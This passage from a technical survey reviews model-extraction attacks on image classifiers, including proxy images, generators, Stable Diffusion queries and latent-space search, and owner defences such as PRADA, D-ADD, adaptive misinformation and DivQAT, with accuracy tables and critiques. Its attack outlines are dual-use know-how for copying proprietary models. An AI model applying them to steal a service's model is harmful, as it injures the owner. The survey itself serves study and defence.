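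| Proxy images | Copy, hard labels (8 million queries) | Copy, soft labels (20 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Drawn shapes | 84.5% | 91.2% |

The drawn shapes are triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles scattered over a plain background, so even crude pictures can help a generator. Photographs from 40 classes worked better. With hard labels and 8 million queries, they produced a better copy than CaBaGE, which uses no real images and reached 89.3%.

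The choice of proxy images matters more when the target has many classes. After 10 million hard-label queries to a CIFAR-100 classifier with 78.5% accuracy, the copy reached 72.8% accuracy with CIFAR-10 photographs as the proxy and 43.6% with shapes. However, CIFAR-10 is an unusually good match for this target.

Sanyal and colleagues also show what a generator can add to a small fixed set. For a CIFAR-10 target with 82.5% accuracy, they list the following scores for copies that used the same CIFAR-100 classes:

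| Attack | 40 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, soft labels | 65.7% | 46.6% |
| DFMS-HL, hard labels | 76.0% | 71.4% |

The generator helped most when the attacker had few images. Ten CIFAR-100 classes contain only 6,000 photographs, while a generator can produce millions of variations on them. Much of the gain could therefore come from the extra queries, and randomly altering the same photographs might have produced some of it.

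DFMS-HL uses 8.1 million queries, about 500 times fewer than an earlier hard-label attack that needed 4 billion. At $0.001 per query, it still costs $8,100, more than three times the estimated cost of labelling the CIFAR-10 images from scratch.

### Adding a hundred private images

Kariyappa and colleagues used real images in a similar way in MAZE-PD ("partial data"), but theirs came from the target's own training set. The attacker has 100 of these images, about 0.2% of the set, and trains a third network, the critic, to score how closely a generated image resembles them. The generator then minimises

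−KL(target, copy) − λ · critic's score

with λ = 10. The first term is MAZE's search for disagreement, and the second keeps the search close to realistic images. Training the critic uses no queries.

With the 100 images, the copies reached 0.97× to 1.00× on all four targets, compared with 0.90× to 0.99× for MAZE. They needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries, but even a 24-fold reduction in the smaller of MAZE's two budgets would leave about 208,000 queries, four times the number of training images in CIFAR-100.

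The 100 images were of little use without a generator. Papernot and colleagues' method did poorly with them on three of the four targets. Private training images are much harder to get than public ones, so MAZE-PD is practical mainly for insiders or when some of the data has leaked.

### Stable Diffusion as a source of queries

An attacker can avoid training a generator by using Stable Diffusion, which already produces realistic pictures. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, the attacker makes 200,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a church" and shrinks them to fit the target's input format. The attacker pretrains the copy on these pictures, using the class named in each prompt as the label, and then sends a small, balanced selection to the target.

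With 5,000 hard-label queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the original. (One passage gives 87% for this budget, but that doesn't fit the paper's figure of 84.2% for 10,000 queries.) Copies trained with the competing generators reached between 10% and 13%.

The pretrained copy already had 80.6% accuracy before the first query, so the 5,000 hard labels from the target added only about one point to reach 81.5%. Without pretraining, accuracy was 47.9%. On a ten-class ImageNet subset, the attack reached 73.6% with only 30 queries. The competing attacks had no such pretraining, so the comparison mostly measures how well Stable Diffusion can generate images of the classes.

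Querying the target helped more when it returned probabilities (soft labels) or had more classes. Soft labels raised the CIFAR-10 score to 88.8% at the same budget. On CIFAR-100, the copy started at 45.5% and reached 60.5% with 150,000 hard-label queries and 72.3% with soft labels. The attacker needs to know the class names, and Stable Diffusion must be able to generate images of those classes.

### Searching a diffusion model's latent space

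DiMEx, which Thesia and Suthar published in January 2026, does not use class prompts to choose its queries. Stable Diffusion makes each picture from a "latent", a block of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. That is too many to search with a few thousand queries, so the attacker searches a much shorter list of numbers, θ, and converts it into a latent with a fixed random matrix A:

z = Aθ

After each round, the attacker uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to predict from the earlier answers which untested values of θ will make the target most uncertain. The attacker turns the best candidate into a latent, adds small random changes to make a group of similar pictures, and sends them all to the target. The attacker trains the copy when the query budget runs out.

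This avoids the slow start because even the first queries are realistic pictures. Thesia and Suthar report the following fidelity with hard labels, in per cent:

| Target | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 35.4 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 25.1 | 62.3 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5 | 68.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets | 15.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 |
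| CIFAR-100 | DFME | 5.0 | 18.0 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | DiMEx | 20.0 | 45.0 | 59.4 |

DiMEx was ahead at the two smaller budgets, but at 2,000 queries it led ordinary public images by only five to seven points on these targets and on SVHN. At 100,000 queries, Knockoff Nets was slightly ahead of DiMEx on two of the study's five targets, GTSRB and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes).

The DFME scores are hard to believe. With DFME's usual settings, 10,000 queries allow only five updates of its generator, yet its copy supposedly agreed with the CIFAR-10 target on 62.3% of images. Beetham and colleagues used 20 million queries to get 68.4% accuracy from DFME with hard labels. Because of these doubtful scores, and because the search can't measure uncertainty from hard labels, DiMEx is weak evidence that searching a latent space works better than sending realistic pictures.

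### Whether these attacks are data-free

Thesia and Suthar call DiMEx data-free because the attacker has neither the target's training data nor similar images. By that definition, sending ImageNet photographs to a house-number classifier would be data-free too, yet they class Knockoff Nets as "data-driven". Sanyal and colleagues use the term even more loosely, calling their attack data-free even when its generator learns from CIFAR-100 photographs. They reserve "completely data-free" for the version with drawn shapes.

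For a generator such as Stable Diffusion, the term is accurate only in that the attacker needs no image files of their own. Stable Diffusion learned from billions of captioned pictures collected from the web, far more than ImageNet contains. These probably include many airplanes, birds and ships, so the pictures it generates of them are closer to related data than to noise. Its advantage over a fixed set is that the attacker can request a particular class and get as many new examples as needed.

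Searching Stable Diffusion's latent space also shares a weakness with using public datasets. A company's industrial scans may be as rare in Stable Diffusion's training data as in ImageNet, so the search is unlikely to produce convincing ones. DFME and MAZE don't depend on public images, so their results are better evidence of what an attacker can do when no suitable public images exist.

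## What the target's owner can do about unrelated queries

Someone who pays for a clothing classifier rarely sends it handwritten digits, so the owner can treat unrelated images as a sign of an attack. The owner can also give false answers to those images while answering honest users normally, or train the target so that its answers are less useful for copying.

### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that compares each customer's queries with one another. For every new image, it finds the nearest earlier image from that customer that the target put in the same class, and records the distance. For an honest customer, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. The attack by Papernot and colleagues breaks this pattern because it makes new images by shifting every pixel of existing ones by a fixed amount. If the shift is 0.1 and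 the image has 784 pixels, the new image lies about √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from the one it came from, so many of the recorded distances are close to the same value.

Once a customer has sent 100 images, PRADA calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when values follow a bell curve. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold. On an MNIST classifier, it detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, only 20 of which were altered images, and raised no false alarms. On a road-sign classifier, the threshold that caught all four attacks tested also caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive photographs of a sign it was approaching, because these are unusually alike.

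PRADA was not designed to detect a fixed set of public images. Some of the simulated honest customers sent the digit classifier postal digits from another dataset or random pixels, and PRADA accepted them all. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PRADA on MNIST digits sent to a clothing classifier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries, PRADA also accepted 95% of the digits.

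Generated queries are easier for PRADA to recognise. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) found that PRADA caught 84% of MAZE's queries and 83% of DisGUIDE's without flagging any honest queries. But when the attack queries came from 100 accounts instead of one, it caught none.

### Filters that judge one image at a time

A filter that doesn't depend on who sent an image avoids this weakness. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli and colleagues placed a second classifier in front of the target. They took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and trained a new final layer to separate the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs.

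When Atli and colleagues tested the filter on new ImageNet photographs, it detected 99% of those sent to the road-sign and eye-disease classifiers, 96% of those sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier and 93% of those sent to the bird classifier. It accepted the same percentages of legitimate images. The results were almost the same with OpenImages photographs, which were not in its training data. But they enlarged CIFAR-10's tiny images to match the ImageNet photographs, so the filter may have partly learned to tell blurred pictures from sharp ones.

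The filter failed when the public set resembled the target's domain. For the classifier that recognizes 256 kinds of objects, many of which also appear in ImageNet, it detected only 63% of the attacker's images and accepted only 56% of honest users' images.

If attacks are rare, even a filter with a small error rate can reject more honest queries than attack queries. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier come from an attacker. A filter that is right 96% of the time on both kinds of image would stop 96 of the attacker's queries and 396 honest ones, so about four in five rejections would be mistakes.

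Schwarzer and colleagues' FlowGuard detects attacks without needing examples of attack images. They train a generative model on legitimate images, use it to calculate how probable each query is, and block the improbable ones. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, FlowGuard detected 96.5% of MAZE's queries and all of DisGUIDE's, whether they came from one account or 100. It also blocked 17% of legitimate queries. They tested each attack in only one run, with 200 attack queries and 200 legitimate ones.

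They did not test public images, which could be harder to detect this way. They cite earlier work in which generative models assigned higher probabilities to SVHN's images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on. A filter that blocks only improbable images would let those house numbers through.

### Judging recent queries together

D-ADD combines information about accounts with information about image content. For each account, it stores the features that the target's network computed for the latest 16 or 32 images. It groups these images by predicted class and compares the average and spread of each group's features with those of the training images in that class. The suspicion score is

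score = Σ (n_c / N) · d_c

where N is the number of stored images, n_c is the number in class c, and d_c is the squared Fréchet distance between the group and the training images. If 12 of 16 images fall in "bag" with a distance of 8 and four in "shirt" with a distance of 4, the score is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. A single digit may look enough like a bag to pass, but a whole group of digits is unlikely to have the same average and spread as a group of bags.

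D-ADD also makes some allowance for honest users whose pictures differ from the training data in background or resolution. Before the comparison, it moves each image's features towards the averages of the classes to which the target assigns high probability. The features of most unrelated images hardly move because they are far from every class.

The table shows the percentage of the attacker's images that each detector accepted when it accepted 95% of honest users' images. The confidence detector flags an image if the target's highest class probability for it is low.

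| Target | Attacker's images | Confidence | PRADA | D-ADD's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 5.3 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 90.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 95.5 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1 | 70.2 | 4.8 |
| 17 kinds of flower | Indoor scenes | 51.2 | 17.7 | 0.0 |

The clothing classifier was confident about most digits, so its confidence is a poor way to detect them, even though they are the unrelated queries a person could spot most easily. D-ADD does much better, partly because it uses many images at once, while the confidence detector uses only one. It still accepted only 2% to 6% of the attacker's images when honest users sent digits or photographs from a different source than the training data.

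### False answers

An owner can answer suspicious queries falsely instead of refusing them, which spoils the attacker's training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020) proposed this in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. The owner adds a detector for out-of-distribution images and a second model that gives incorrect predictions. In-distribution images get the target's prediction, out-of-distribution images get the incorrect one, and borderline images can get a mixture of both. They report that the defense lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% and the accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

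D-ADD returns a random answer when an account's score is too high. Mei and colleagues compared the two defences on the dataset pairs from the table above, and also tested D-ADD against DFME. The target returned soft labels. The table below gives the copies' accuracy in per cent.

| Target | Public images, no defence | Public images, adaptive misinformation | Public images, D-ADD | DFME, no defence | DFME, D-ADD |
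|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2 | 83.5 | 10.2 | 98.9 | 13.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 48.7 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 87.5 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 77.2 | 12.4 | 91.1 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 3.2 | 52.3 | 1.1 |
| 17 kinds of flower | 82.4 | 27.2 | 6.9 | 64.1 | 5.9 |

Without a defence, querying a clothing classifier with images of digits again produced a poor copy, but querying a digit classifier with images of clothing produced a very good one.

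Adaptive misinformation helped least on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the attacker's images resembled the target's own. The CIFAR-100 copy scored slightly higher with the defence than without it, perhaps because the two scores come from different experiments. D-ADD reduced every copy to roughly the level of guessing, whether the queries were public or generated. It also worked against DFMS-HL, which uses hard labels.

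D-ADD only slightly reduced the target's accuracy for honest users whose images came from the same source as the training data. The largest loss was 0.37 points, on CIFAR-100, although the paper's text puts the worst case below 0.1%. The defense's main weakness is that it depends on accounts, and an attacker could use many of them. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the attacker would need thousands. They assume that an attack with public images takes six million queries, but their own experiments used at most 60,000, so their estimate of the accounts needed is too high for such attacks.

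### An altered target that adds false borders

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* describes another target that gives false answers, which was built to measure how much attackers depend on unrelated images and is not a finished defence. If the target's highest probability for an image is below a threshold, a false model answers instead. This model has five reference points for each class, and each point is assigned a class other than its own. The model finds the point nearest to the image's features and returns a typical answer for the class assigned to it. Similar images therefore tend to get the same wrong class, and the answers look ordinary. The attacker has to learn extra borders without knowing which ones matter, as in the paper's example with lines.

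The researchers softened the target's probabilities with a temperature of 2 before applying the threshold. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave 59% of random images a top probability above 0.90 before softening, and almost none after it. But softening also lowers the top probability for legitimate users' queries. An image with probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 would get 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06 after softening, so a threshold of 0.90 would send it to the false model.

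With the threshold at 0.90 and no softening, the false model answered 4.7% of honest queries, and the target's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.2%. With softening at the same threshold, the false model answered 15.9% of honest queries, and accuracy fell to 84.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 while keeping softening reduced the share to 7.4% and left the target 91.4% accurate. A better detector than simple confidence should reduce these losses in accuracy.

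The researchers tested the altered target against attackers who had some CIFAR-10 training images and added unrelated queries: SVHN images, CIFAR-100 images, random images or 20 million queries generated by DFME. The copy's accuracy fell close to what the training images alone would give, and sometimes below it. Attackers with the fewest training images lost the most accuracy because they relied most on the other queries.

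The effect was weaker on a language task when the queries were Wikipedia sentences or sequences of real words. These queries share many common words with the task's own sentences, so the target was often confident about them and returned its true answer.

### Training choices that help or hinder copying

Some owners train their models on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that this can make the models easier to copy. They queried MNIST classifiers with FashionMNIST images, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers with ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Copies of adversarially trained targets were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of ordinary targets.

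Copies of adversarially trained SVHN classifiers were more accurate than the copy of an ordinary one, especially with few queries. With 15,000 queries, the ordinary classifier's copy reached 57.2% accuracy, while copies of eight adversarially trained versions averaged 61.9%. The best of the eight reached 65.4%, but the average is the fairer comparison because there was only one ordinary classifier. With 50,000 queries, the ordinary classifier's copy reached 84.3% and the others averaged 85.6%, which narrowed the gap from 4.7 percentage points to 1.3.

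This may be because adversarial training makes a target's probabilities less extreme, so each soft label reveals more about the other classes. The copies also acquired some of the target's resistance to adversarial examples. Adversarial training is not a defence against copying, though an owner may still have good reason to use it.

Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, changed the training of quantised networks, which store their weights with fewer bits so that they can run on small devices. Ordinary quantisation-aware training minimises the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the true labels. DivQAT also rewards the quantised network for giving different probabilities from the original one:

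loss = cross-entropy − α · KL(quantised, original)

A larger α pushes the probabilities further apart, while the cross-entropy keeps the correct class most probable as far as possible. The attacker therefore learns from distorted probabilities. The table shows percentage accuracy for the original network, then for the DivQAT version. The public queries were up to 50,000 CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 target and CIFAR-10 images for the others. The generators used 20 million queries.

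| Target | Target itself | Copy, public images | Copy, DFME | Copy, MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 76.5 | 57.2 → 30.6 | 32.3 → 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.3 → 57.6 | 36.0 → 34.7 | 14.1 → 4.3 | 6.4 → 1.8 |
| GTSRB | 92.3 → 93.1 | 56.1 → 48.0 | 64.0 → 35.2 | 26.7 → 6.8 |
| SVHN | 94.2 → 90.7 | 90.8 → 79.0 | 93.1 → 15.9 | 92.8 → 7.8 |

Distorting the target's answers hindered copying with public images much less than copying with generated ones. Khaled and colleagues explain that distorted answers also make a generator's later queries worse, which cannot happen when the queries come from a fixed set of public images.

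The size of the difference is less certain, because some of the drop under DivQAT may come from MAZE being unstable. Simply quantising the SVHN network after training hardly changed the network's own accuracy, but the MAZE copy's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 50.1%.

If the owner would quantise the network anyway, it is fairer to compare DivQAT with ordinary quantisation-aware training. Against that baseline, DivQAT lowered the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points and lowered the accuracy of the copy made with public images by only 3.1. The result was better for the owner on SVHN, where the target lost 3.5 points and the copy lost 11.8. DivQAT is also designed for services that return probabilities, and Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work against attacks that need only the top class.

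### Users who already have the right images

Detectors and false answers work only if the attacker's images differ from those of honest users. Atli and colleagues expect their filter to do no better than chance at recognising honest queries if the attacker has a large collection of images similar to the training data. They consider this realistic because search engines and data vendors can supply images from almost any domain. Authentication, limits on the number of queries and large upfront charges can slow the attacker down, but they make the service less useful to honest users.

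A small collection of the kind of images the target classifies can produce a moderately good copy. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, 600 clothing images alone produced a copy of the FashionMNIST classifier with 73.9% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for a copy made with 60,000 digit images when the target had no defence. For CIFAR-10, 5,000 such images produced a copy with 70.5% accuracy.

D-ADD stopped attackers from gaining more by mixing clothing images with unrelated ones. With 600 clothing images among the digits, the copy's accuracy was 81.0% without the defence and 13.7% with it. But a user who sends only clothing images looks like any other customer. According to *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, no defence can stop an attacker who holds in-distribution data unless it also corrupts the target's answers on its own task, which honest users pay for.
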